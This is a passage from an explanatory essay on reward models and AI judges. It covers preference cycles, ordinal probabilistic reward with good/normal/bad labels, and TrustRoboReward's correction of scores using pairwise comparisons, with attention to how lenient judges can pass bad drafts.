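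Fitting scores to all the comparisons would produce a consistent order, but Munos and colleagues showed that scores fitted to a cycle depend on which pairs the judge saw. A cycle may mean that the judge used a different criterion for each pair, perhaps comparing one pair on dose and another on layout. Asking about each requirement separately may remove the cycle. If a draft beats one barely acceptable reference and loses to another, the overseer has good reason to ask a person.

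### Ratings with fixed meanings

Another approach is to train a reward model on comparisons and quality labels together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities over an ordered list of ratings. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = sum over all ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Suppose A is equally likely to get a 2 or a 3, and B is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding five points to every rating would not change the result. Training also pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom, so a fatal draft could get a high rating just because it wins.

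The paper's remedy is to label answers good, normal or bad and give each label its own part of the scale. If "bad" covers ratings 1 to 3 and drafts A and B both have that label, training pushes A towards 3 and B towards 1. A then ranks above B but stays below any pass mark of 4 or more.

The labels hardly affected how well the models ranked answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks changed from 74.2% to 73.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 73.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model. That is encouraging, since the labels add information about how good an answer is with little loss in ranking accuracy. But these benchmarks test which answer is better, so the results don't show whether answers rated "good" are actually good.

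*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to correct scores. GPT-5-mini scored videos of robots at work, and answers to questions about such videos, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also compared them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the scores put the two items in the opposite order from the comparison. The team trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to remove the contradictions.

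In the paper's example, four items have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3. The comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third, so their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes every reversal from the training data, provided the comparisons contain no cycles. Fewer than 1% of the groups contained cycles, partly because no group had more than three items, and experts relabelled the groups that did.

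The team proves that, if the comparisons are correct, the editing never moves a group's scores further from the true ones overall before rounding. But the editing can't detect when all the scores are too high. If a lenient judge gives the two fatal drafts a 5 and a 4 and ranks them in the same order, both scores stay unchanged.

The results fit this limitation. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the method agreed with its own comparisons more often than one trained on the raw labels (71.9% against 64.8%). Its accuracy on absolute scores was only slightly higher, at 74.49 out of 100 against 73.18, which is an average error of about 1.02 points instead of 1.07 on the five-point scale. This gain required a second stage of training on the edited scores. Without that stage, absolute accuracy was 72.49, slightly below the model trained on the raw labels.

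An average error of one point is large if the pass mark is 3, because many items that deserve a 2 could pass. The editing can also move an item across the pass mark. In the four-item example, the first item's score rises from 2 to 3 because it beat an item that had scored 3. But the other item's score may have been the mistake, in which case both should have failed.
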